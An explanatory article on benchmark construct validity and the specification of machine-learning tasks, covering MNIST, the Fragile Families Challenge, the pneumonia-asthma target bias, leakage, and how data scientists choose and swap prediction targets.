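# Task specification and construct validity in machine learning benchmarks, and declarations that a problem is solved

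## What is a benchmark, and when does its score support a claim about a task?

A benchmark in machine learning is a standard test on which researchers compare systems. It has a fixed set of examples, a rule for scoring answers and a public record of the scores. Since the late 1980s benchmarks have been the main way of measuring progress in speech recognition, translation, image classification and many other tasks. Most people who read a score want to know something broader, such as whether machines can now translate, diagnose or reason. Psychologists faced the same difficulty of drawing broader conclusions from test scores much earlier, with tests of intelligence and personality, and much of the vocabulary for handling it comes from them.

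MNIST is a small example of the gap between a benchmark score and a claim about a task. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced it in 1998 as a test in which a system has to name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The best systems now get 99.87% of the 10,000 test images right, and researchers regard the benchmark as essentially "solved" (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). The digits were written by about 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau and 500 American high school students (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, "Datasets", in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, 2023). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which first released the images, used the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. MNIST's makers shuffled the two groups together, then scaled and centred every digit. A system therefore meets the same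 mix of adults' and teenagers' handwriting in training and in testing, whereas NIST's split would have tested whether a system trained on adults' handwriting could read teenagers'.

So the 99.87% describes performance on tidy digits from those writers. People can read nearly every digit in MNIST, whereas an older collection from the US Postal Service contains a fair number that people cannot read. The score is still fairly direct evidence that computers can read handwritten digits, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think it reasonable to use a recogniser trained on MNIST in practice. Most benchmark scores are much less direct evidence for claims about the tasks they represent.

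### The parts of a benchmark and where they came from

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, which fixes what the system must predict; a dataset, with one portion for training and another for evaluation; a metric, such as the percentage of correct answers; and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, point out that a dataset and a metric together make a complete problem, without reference to anything outside them. The pair becomes a benchmark when someone presents it as an indicator of progress on a wider task, which is a claim about the world that the data alone cannot make true.

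Benchmarks of this kind grew out of a funding problem. The US Defence Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was one of the main funders of early AI research, and researchers promised it machine translation and object recognition within months or a few years. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Researchers didn't deliver what they had promised, the government cut funding, and by the mid-1980s many agencies hesitated to pay for AI at all. In response, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation. Under a 1986 speech recognition programme, he enlisted NIST to prepare shared datasets and graded the programme by how well systems did on them.

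The arrangement became known as the common task framework. Entrants work on the same problem with the same public training data, and the organiser scores every entry on data they have not seen. The computational linguist Kenneth Church later called Wayne's programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Funders could plot progress from year to year, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of the framework's principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on reading handwritten characters, and had mailed his data to other researchers. The framework has since spread well beyond engineering. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein-structure models that had succeeded on CASP, a long-running benchmark challenge.

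The framework gained rigour by narrowing the task it measured. Wayne's programme paid for TIMIT, a speech dataset of about five hours in which 630 people each speak ten sentences. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, about 70% were men, and 92% were white. The makers left a few speakers with foreign accents off the published disc. The *intended task*, what people want a system to do, was recognising speech. The *measured task*, what the items, labels and scoring rule reward, was recognising short sentences spoken by this group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find it unsurprising, given such data, that early speech recognisers worked better for some groups of speakers than for others.

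### A task in words and a task in examples

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, makes this difference precise. A language task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from English sentences to German ones. It can be specified by its *intension*, a description in words that relies on concepts, such as "translation", that exist independently of any dataset, or by its *extension*, a list of example pairs. To get from the description to the list, someone has to write instructions for the people who produce or label the examples. "Classify the entailment relation between two sentences" becomes a request to mark whether sentence B could normally describe a situation that sentence A describes well, and including the word "normally" is already a decision about what entailment means. Going from the description to the examples is the *operationalisation*, the choice of concrete data,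 labels and scoring rule to represent the task.

Schlangen distinguishes *verifying* a dataset, which means checking that each answer is correct under the task's description in words, from *validating* it, which means arguing that the examples as a whole represent the task. Researchers have far less settled procedures for validation. For example, a set of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass verification but fail validation if the task were called "image description", though it would do well enough for "giraffe image description".

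One can also remove information that the task should require and see whether a model still succeeds. Suppose a dataset asks whether statements about pictures are true, and the true statements are exactly those that mention giraffes. A model could then score perfectly without seeing the pictures. Something similar happened with the first large dataset of questions about images, on which models without any visual input performed competitively. Other researchers then built a less biased version.

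According to Schlangen, a good argument that a dataset D is a fair sample of a task T may be enough, at first, to count success on D as success on T. Better support comes from a second dataset, D′, that operationalises the same task differently. A similar learning algorithm should be able to learn D′ too, and the model that learned from D should do well on D′ without starting from scratch. The second result is stronger evidence than the first.

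*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) extends the distinction beyond language tasks and adds that what a benchmark's creators must show depends on why people care about the task. If the task has a direct use, such as transcribing audio, the benchmark has to match that use, and its data have to resemble the data the system will receive in use. If the task matters as a sign of a human-like capability, somebody must show that success relies on abilities that can be defined without mentioning the task and that carry over to other tasks. Otherwise the claim is only that the task requires the ability to do the task, which is true of every task and supports no further conclusion. Schlangen observes that papers introducing benchmarks seldom explain how the task depends on such abilities.

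### What the score estimates

Before any claim about a task there is a more modest statistical one, about new examples of the same kind. Let *f* be a model, D_e the evaluation set of inputs x_i with correct answers y_i, and ℓ a function that assigns a penalty to each prediction. The *empirical error* is the average penalty on the evaluation set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

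On MNIST the penalty is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so the best empirical error is 13/10,000, or 0.0013. The *expected error* is the average penalty over the whole population of cases from which the evaluation set came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\,Y\big)\big]$$

Nobody can observe this second quantity, so the *holdout method*, which keeps some data out of training and tests on them, uses the first to estimate it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the estimate is sound: the evaluation data must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The guarantee covers only that distribution. If all three conditions held for MNIST, 13 errors in 10,000 would put the expected error between roughly 0.07% and 0.22%, with 95% confidence.

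Independence fails when test items leak into training. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, had duplicates in the training set, and that removing them lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. Independence also fails, less obviously, when researchers test a model, adjust it, and test again on the same items, sometimes tens of thousands of times across a field. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned of this "training on the testing data" in a 1973 textbook. The damage has been smaller than the theory allows for. Liao and colleagues report little or no overfitting from reuse on MNIST, the reading benchmark SQuAD, the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings and more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle. They caution that most of these studies concern classification, and that nobody fully understands why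 reuse does so little harm.

### From one benchmark to wider claims

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. The scores are the same whatever one wants to conclude from them, so a more ambitious conclusion needs more support from A. Freiesleben and Zezulka order common inferences from narrow to ambitious.

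| Inference from score *s* | Kind of validity | What the step further requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system would score *s* on new examples from the same source | Internal | Evaluation data independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and plentiful |
| It would score *s* on other benchmarks for the same task | External | Stable performance across related problems and datasets; a metric whose scores are informative about other metrics |
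| It performs at level *s* on the task described in words | Content | A learning problem that captures the task, data that represent its categories, a metric that reflects doing it well |
| It has usefulness *s* in an application | Consequential | A metric that reflects the costs and benefits of right and wrong answers; test conditions that match conditions of use |
| No system could do better than the best score *s* | Auxiliary | Models varied enough to come near the best possible one; data that include every relevant feature |

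The order is not strict. For example, an agency with one well-defined use for a system may care little about other benchmarks and a lot about consequences.

The second step depends on whether the claim is about the level of a score or the ranking of the systems. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, one of them ImageNet, by following the original procedures, every model lost accuracy, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that a sentence such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" has no truth value, because the number depends so heavily on the data. A safer conclusion to draw from a leaderboard is that model A classifies images better than model B.

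Weather forecasting shows how difficult the fourth step can be even when the earlier ones are reasonably sound. WeatherBench scores forecasting models against a careful reconstruction of past global weather, using variables and metrics that meteorologists chose on theoretical grounds. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine-learning model to beat the leading operational forecasting system on several of WeatherBench's main measures. An energy company would still have reason to hesitate before using GraphCast to plan supply, because it gives single values without estimates of uncertainty. At longer ranges, it also tends towards smooth, blurred forecasts, which keep average error down but miss storms. The standard metrics treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but for a grid operator, overestimating sunshine risks a blackout, while underestimating it risks only a temporary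 surplus. WeatherBench lets users write their own metrics, so Freiesleben and Zezulka see these as gaps in current practice that a user could fix.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call this problem *construct validity*. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish it from three older kinds of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with some later outcome, and concurrent validity if they correlate with an outcome from the same time. It has content validity if its items are a fair sample of a universe of items of interest to the tester. Construct validity is needed when nobody accepts any outcome or universe of items as a fully adequate definition of the quality being tested. Cronbach and Meehl call such a quality a *construct*, which they define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test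 performance". A spelling test can sample from a universe of words, but there is no comparable universe for anxiety or reasoning.

Their worked example is about anxiety. Suppose that scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another possible explanation is that it measures academic ambition. Further correlations can help decide between the two, though no single one is enough. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, all as a theory of anxiety would predict. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, though a measure of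 ambition presumably would. Later writers call the expected correlations convergent evidence and the near absence of correlation with social class and vocational aims discriminant evidence.

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, brought the various kinds of validity together. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he treats content, prediction and even the social consequences of testing as aspects of one judgement about what scores mean, and he considers validity a property of that meaning, not of the test. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which the tester sets out the chain of inferences from score to conclusion, then looks for evidence for and against each inference. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of a test with 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. Modest evidence is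 enough to interpret the score as achievement in one course, but a more ambitious interpretation of the same answers needs much more.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects the view that validity depends on how well someone has justified a conclusion from test scores. It treats validity as a fact about the world: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity then belongs to the test, which is either valid or not. Critics of Messick's broad version of the justification view complain that it doesn't tell testers where to start or stop looking for evidence. The causal definition is clear on that point, but it requires the attribute to exist. "Image classification" is a family of jobs that people have grouped together, and it is not obvious what single property of a model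 would cause its scores on all of them.

Freiesleben and Zezulka side with Kane because they are concerned with which conclusions people may draw from a score. This view seems more useful for judging declarations that a machine has solved a task, since people often use one score to support several claims, some much broader than others. The causal question still matters, because anyone who says that a benchmark measures a model's reasoning ability is postulating an attribute of the model. Cronbach and Meehl, however, were writing about attributes of people.

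Messick names two ways in which a test can measure its construct badly. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, as the giraffe photographs do for image description. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can make a test irrelevantly hard, as when difficult prose in a history exam penalises poor readers who know their history. It can also make a test irrelevantly easy, as when a stray clue gives the answer away or a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. Questions about pictures are irrelevantly easy if a model can answer them without the pictures, as are test items that were in the training data. Messick thinks both failures affect every test to some degree. He also warns that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. For example, skill in explaining mathematics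 is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of a test of broader "mathematical power".

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 produced low scores, which needed as much interpretation as the high scores that most benchmark disputes concern. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe how they ran it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from a long-term study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They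 could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers used some of the other half for a running leaderboard and kept the rest for the final scoring, in which 160 teams took part.

The score compared each prediction ŷ with the bare strategy of predicting the training average ȳ for everyone:

$$R^2_{\text{holdout}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

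A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A simple regression on four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

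Freiesleben and Zezulka use a four-step argument from Messick to test the conclusion that lives are inherently unpredictable. They define the intended inference, specify the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and restrict the inference to what the evidence supports.

The inference that the best scores mark the upper limit of what anyone could predict is on the last row of the table, so it needs the auxiliary conditions as well as the earlier ones. The earlier conditions are reasonably well met. Entrants could not see the final data, and experts had designed the survey. The sample was small enough that the winner for grades changed more than half the time when the organisers resampled the evaluation data, but that hardly matters when every entry did badly. Comparisons between outcomes are less reliable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable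 approach* (2025), a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, notes that 21% of carers in the training data had lost a job while only 6% of families had faced eviction, and that R² values are hard to compare across events of such different frequency.

The auxiliary conditions are where the inference gives way. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. Here X stands for the recorded features, Y for the outcome and f̂ for the prediction rule that a team learned from its training sample:

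$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is *irreducible error*, the spread of outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical. The second is *learning error*, the distance between the prediction and the true average for such people. The challenge measured only the sum. A low score could result from features that contain little information about the future, or from features that contain a lot when 2,121 training cases are too few to learn it. The second explanation is plausible, because even a model limited to 1,000 expert-chosen features and their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 parameters to estimate. The teams' predictions resembled each other far more than they resembled the true outcomes, but this could happen under either explanation,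 since all the teams were learning from the same small sample.

Error is also "irreducible" only relative to the chosen features. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children's grades were far from the best model's prediction. Some causes came after the last survey. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. Charles spent one term of online school in the basement playing video games and reported a grade average of 1.75, where the model had predicted 3.15. Other causes were already present but missing from the data. Lola, who beat her prediction by 0.7 of a grade point, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning. Still others were recorded too coarsely. Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but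 they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Better surveys could capture the neighbour and the fights, but no survey at age 9 could have recorded the later death of Bella's father.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work in which predictions of hourly wages in middle age scored 0.53 on the same measure, while total income and employment status remained hard to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports successful predictions from essays by Britons born in 1958, a kind of data the challenge did not have. The families in the challenge were also poorer than average, and 15 is a volatile age.

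The fourth step leaves a narrower claim. Many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but individual predictions will probably be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups, and a simple model will often do about as well as a complex one. Salganik and colleagues had limited their result to six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people. Lundberg and colleagues go somewhat further, though they call it speculation. Their interviews identified no short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better, and adding more features makes learning harder unless the number of cases grows too. They expect low accuracy to be normal for predictions from long-term surveys, except when the horizon is very short or an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well.

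## How should the intended task be specified before data and features are chosen?

The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge chose the outcomes, the ages and the scoring rule before any team built a model. Their job was easier than most, because no school or agency was waiting to act on the predictions. Hospitals and lenders usually want a prediction to help them make a decision, so their task description has to cover that decision too.

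*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. A short description such as "predict who will die of pneumonia" leaves at least seven things about the task undecided.

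1. *Who will act on the output, and how.* A doctor will either admit the patient or send the patient home.
2. *The unit and the population.* The unit is one adult with pneumonia whom nobody has admitted yet. Patients already on a ward are a different population, since a doctor has judged them ill enough to be there.
3. *The moment of prediction, and what is known then.* This might be the first examination, when the doctor knows the patient's history but has few test results.
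4. *The outcome, including what would happen under which action.* The doctor needs to know the risk of death at home and the risk of death in hospital. Any one patient's record can show the result of only one of these.
5. *The cost of each kind of error.* Sending home someone who then dies is far worse than an unnecessary admission. But unnecessary admissions cost money, and hospitals are dangerous places for people with weak immune systems.
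6. *The cases excluded.* The project's data cover only adults, which rules out children. One might also exclude patients so ill that no doctor would think of sending them home.
7. *The result that would count as failure.* For example, the project could reject any model that rates a group as low-risk when doctors know it to be high-risk, however accurate the model is overall. Somebody has to write this down before the scores arrive, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a disappointing result is good enough.

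### Estimands

*What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021), a social statistics paper, asks researchers to state the *estimand* of every quantitative study, meaning the quantity the analysis is supposed to find, in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* summarises the paper's three-step procedure for people who test predictive models. The researcher first sets a *theoretical estimand*, which consists of a quantity defined for each unit and a target population. The researcher then defines an *empirical estimand*, which involves only observable data, and gives an argument linking it to the theoretical one. The researcher chooses an estimation method only after these two steps.

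*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, uses the example of how low birth weight affects inflammation at age 21. The effect for each person is the difference between the inflammation they would have after a birth weight under 2,500 grams and the inflammation they would have after a normal birth weight. Nobody can observe both in the same person, but the effect still has a clear meaning, and stating it shows how much the researcher will have to assume.

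An estimand specifies the population and the outcome, which are decisions 2 and 4, and may also settle the exclusions. It need not specify who will act, the consequences of errors or what would count as failure, because a study may aim only to learn something. For a system that will guide decisions, those entries are just as important. Writing down the target before choosing a model is useful in both settings, because in machine learning it is tempting to let the dataset column being predicted define the task.

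### Two targets in the pneumonia data

The pneumonia project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

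Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the case, notes that asthmatics have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A model that had learned the pattern could have led doctors to send these patients home.

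The mistake is easier to see in notation. Let *X* be what the doctor knows at the moment of decision, *A* the care that the patient goes on to receive, and *Y* = 1 if the patient dies. A model trained on the records estimates the risk of death *as treated*:

$$r_{\text{treated}}(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid X=x)\,P(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$$

This is an average over the kinds of care that similar patients received, weighted by how often they received each. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs something else:

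$$r_{\text{home}}(x) = P(Y^{\text{home}}=1 \mid X=x)$$

Here *Y*<sup>home</sup> is what would happen to the patient at home, whether or not the patient actually goes home. The difference between the risk at home and the matching risk in hospital, *r*<sub>home</sub>(*x*) − *r*<sub>hospital</sub>(*x*), would be an even better target, since it is how much admission would reduce the risk.

The two targets can differ widely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of asthmatics go to intensive care, where 6% of them die, and 5% stay at home, where 30% die. Their risk of death as treated is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 30% = 7.2%. They would look safer than the average patient in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later analysed, where 10.86% of 14,199 patients died. If the asthmatics who stayed at home were typical of the rest, an asthmatic sent home would have a 30% risk of death.

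Learning *r*<sub>home</sub> from records can be very difficult. The records must include enough similar patients whom doctors did send home, and the doctors must have had no unrecorded reasons for their choice that also bear on survival. If they sent home only the mildest cases, the deaths at home understate the risk for everyone else. An experiment could measure *r*<sub>home</sub>, but sending asthmatics home at random would be unethical. Writing the target down before training would have shown that the records might not be enough to learn it.

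Patients' risk under current care is the right target for some purposes. An insurer forecasting next year's deaths would need this estimate, and would be right to expect fewer deaths among asthmatics.

Caruana and colleagues describe several possible repairs to the neural networks, such as retraining without asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling every asthmatic as having died. But the project's researchers gave up on the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had picked up the same asthma pattern but let people change the weight on asthma by hand.

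Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the 14,199 patients. It too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. Deleting or reversing such a term makes the model safer, but it replaces an estimate with an expert's judgement and doesn't estimate *r*<sub>home</sub>. It may well lower the test score too, since the asthmatics in the test set received the same intensive care as those in the training set.

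### From target variable to acquired data

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023), a philosopher of measurement, treats the pneumonia case as an example of a common problem. Tal describes a chain of four levels, where each level after the first is a more concrete substitute for the one above it.

| Level | In the pneumonia case | Error between this level and the one above |
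|---|---|---|
| Target variable: the quantity the decision maker wants | Whether the patient would die if all patients received the same care | |
| Intended label: the actual fact that the labels should record | Whether the patient died under the care received | Target specification bias |
| Actual label: the result of gathering evidence about that fact | The death or survival that the hospital established | Label bias |
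| Acquired data: the entry in the dataset | The value in the mortality column | Data acquisition error |

The lower levels of the pneumonia data were sound, since there is no reason to think anybody miscounted deaths. The fault was *target specification bias*, a mismatch between the target the decision maker defines and the one the labels represent. More data from the same hospital would not have exposed it, because the new patients would have received the same unequal care. Tal therefore thinks that the usual count of matches between predictions and labels overstates how accurate a medical model is for the person using it.

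Diagnosis has the same difficulty. A model for skin cancer might learn from highly reliable biopsy results. But Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data may contain too few of their early cancers. A doctor wants to know what a timely and accurate examination would find, but the records contain the findings of the examinations that took place. A *proxy label*, such as medical cost used in place of health need, measures a different kind of quantity and can sometimes be replaced with a better label, whereas Tal's bias remains even when the label is of the right kind.

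Tal borrows the remedy from the science of measurement. The second, as a unit of time, is defined by a caesium atom that nothing disturbs. No such atom exists, so each of the dozen or so best atomic clocks departs from the definition in its own way. Physicists estimate how far off each clock is and include the remaining uncertainty in its reported accuracy. Tal would like medical models to come with a similar estimate, though methods for producing one are at an early stage.

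One could object that machine learning isn't meant to predict what would happen in imaginary circumstances, and that a model is accurate if it fits the real world. Tal replies that this confuses the intended label with the target variable. The reply is convincing where past decisions shaped the labels and the next decision will change the outcome, as with hospital admission. It is less convincing elsewhere. For example, a power company's plans don't affect the sunshine, so recorded weather is a good target for a weather model.

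"The same care for all" also needs more detail before it can serve as a target. A doctor could not decide whom to send home using only predictions of how patients would fare if all of them received intensive care. Tal accepts that doctors may need several such predictions, one for each treatment, and that deciding what to hold equal takes medical knowledge.

### The moment of prediction and leakage

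*Leakage* occurs when a model learns or is tested with information that it could not have in use. A common form is a feature that nobody would know yet when making the prediction. Fixing the moment of prediction gives a simple test for this. If *t*₀ is that moment and *I*(*t*₀) is all the information that exists by then, every feature must be something one can compute from *I*(*t*₀):

$$X = h\big(I(t_0)\big)$$

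The pneumonia data show why it matters exactly when the model runs. One of the 46 features is whether the patient was "admitted through ER" (the emergency room). As worded, it describes an admission, but the model was meant to help decide whether to admit the patient. Another feature is blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, which the dataset records as 0 when nobody measured it or when staff assumed it was normal. The later model predicted a lower risk for patients with a 0, and Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The feature therefore contains a doctor's impression of the patient, which is legitimate only if the model runs after the doctor has chosen the tests, because the impression doesn't exist before then.

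In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found earlier reviews that reported leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers in all. They then examined research on predicting civil wars, where some political scientists had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. Of 12 papers whose code and data they could check, four contained errors, and these were the four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models.

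One of the four papers used features that were stand-ins for the outcome, which the test above rules out. The fault in the other three was less obvious. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so information about the test cases could reach the model, and the other two reused the resulting dataset. Catching this requires asking when each *value* became available, as well as when each variable did. Fixing *t*₀ doesn't prevent every kind of leakage, though. Duplicates of training items in the test set, like those in CIFAR-100, can pass the test above and still inflate the score.

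### How practitioners choose a target

All of this assumes that people can define a target before looking for data. Studies of data scientists at work suggest that they often start with the data they have and look for a target it can support.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) is based on six months that one of the two spent working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

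The staff first agreed that a good lead for a dealer was a person whom that dealer would finance, so the task was to match people to dealers. But few dealers shared their financing decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores. It had these for about 10% of leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of being financed, and the task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500. Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which spans that threshold, and for them the models did little better than chance. Free tax data by postcode didn't help, the team decided against buying better data, and the company eventually halted the project.

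Everyone kept calling the goal "lead quality", even though its definition had changed. Someone with a score of 480 whom one dealer would gladly finance is a good lead for that dealer under the first definition and a bad lead for every dealer under the last. Passi and Barocas don't regard the first as plainly better, since a model trained on dealers' past decisions would repeat the dealers' prejudices. They argue that the team created lead quality by choosing how to measure it, and that no fixed quantity existed beforehand. This is a real objection to specifying the task in advance, because sometimes there is no settled target to write down. But CarCorp knew from the start that it would use the output to send a person's details to a dealer, and this was enough to show that the final version could no longer be used to choose which dealer.

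Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar habits when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees judged a possible target by five criteria:

- validity, or whether it captures the intended concept
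- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability to other places and institutions
- the resources it requires

They were flexible about validity but much stricter about performance. One did not go ahead with a project if the AUC was below 0.7. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably because performance is reported as a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

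When a target failed one of the criteria, interviewees often *swapped* it for another. One interviewee who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood markers already in the data. The markers were so close to the definition of the new outcome that it was unclear whether the model had predicted anything. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

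Working from the data also exposed problems that planning had missed. One interviewee copied the standard metric for automated essay marking, and the resulting model almost never gave the top mark. Some pupils submitted 30 to 60 attempts trying to get it. The interviewee then chose a metric that gave pupils some chance of a perfect score. The interviews help explain why experienced people don't simply write a specification and follow it, but with only fifteen interviewees, recruited through the researchers' own networks, they can't show how common any of this is.

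### Does quick feedback pull people towards easy targets?

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested part of this in an experiment. They asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose a target for a model that would find students whose mental health, or whose academic performance, had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each task, participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey answers or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The researchers had arranged the options so that the relevant ones were harder to predict. The mental health options ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing.

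The software trained a model for any target within moments and showed the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it found. Each participant used two of the four versions of the software, and 24 people used each version. One version offered no recommendations. The others ranked the targets by sensitivity, by relevance to the goal, or by both. A language model scored relevance by comparing the wording of the target with that of the goal. Its scores agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

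People who saw no relevance score chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant, whether or not they had recommendations. The differences in relevance were large, at 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations. Without recommendations, participants tended to start with relevant targets and then move to ones with higher sensitivity. They described their final choice as "moderately relevant" in every condition, so they don't seem to have noticed the change. Guo and colleagues call this *performance bias*.

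The study's main analysis measured relevance with the same score that half the conditions displayed, which gave those conditions an advantage. When the researchers used the participants' own judgements of relevance instead, ranking by sensitivity still led to worse choices, but the difference between no recommendations and the combined ranking shrank to about 0.75 standard deviations and was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.066). Every version gave quick feedback, so the experiment cannot show that speed causes the drift. Still, it gives fairly good evidence that people choose less relevant targets when a system puts the easily predicted ones first. It is unknown whether experts would do the same.

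### Which revisions are harmless?

One reason to specify a task in advance is that people who revise it while looking only at the scores may end up with a different task without realising it. However, a first description is often wrong or impossible to carry out, and people may discover this only by trying. Both concerns seem valid, so it matters what a given revision changes.

A revision is harmless if it leaves the target variable unchanged and makes the labels measure it more accurately. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees had to define animal diseases such as diabetes in dogs, for which no mature coding scheme existed. The interviewee and a vet read clinical notes, looked for animals that the current definition misclassified, and changed the rules, repeating this 20 to 30 times. Another interviewee wanted to know whether new material on a learning platform helped poor readers,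 but had proper reading test scores from only a few schools. The interviewee used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a substitute and checked it against those scores. Changing the algorithm is also harmless, as is adding features that pass the test for *t*₀, as long as the team doesn't use the final test data to make these choices.

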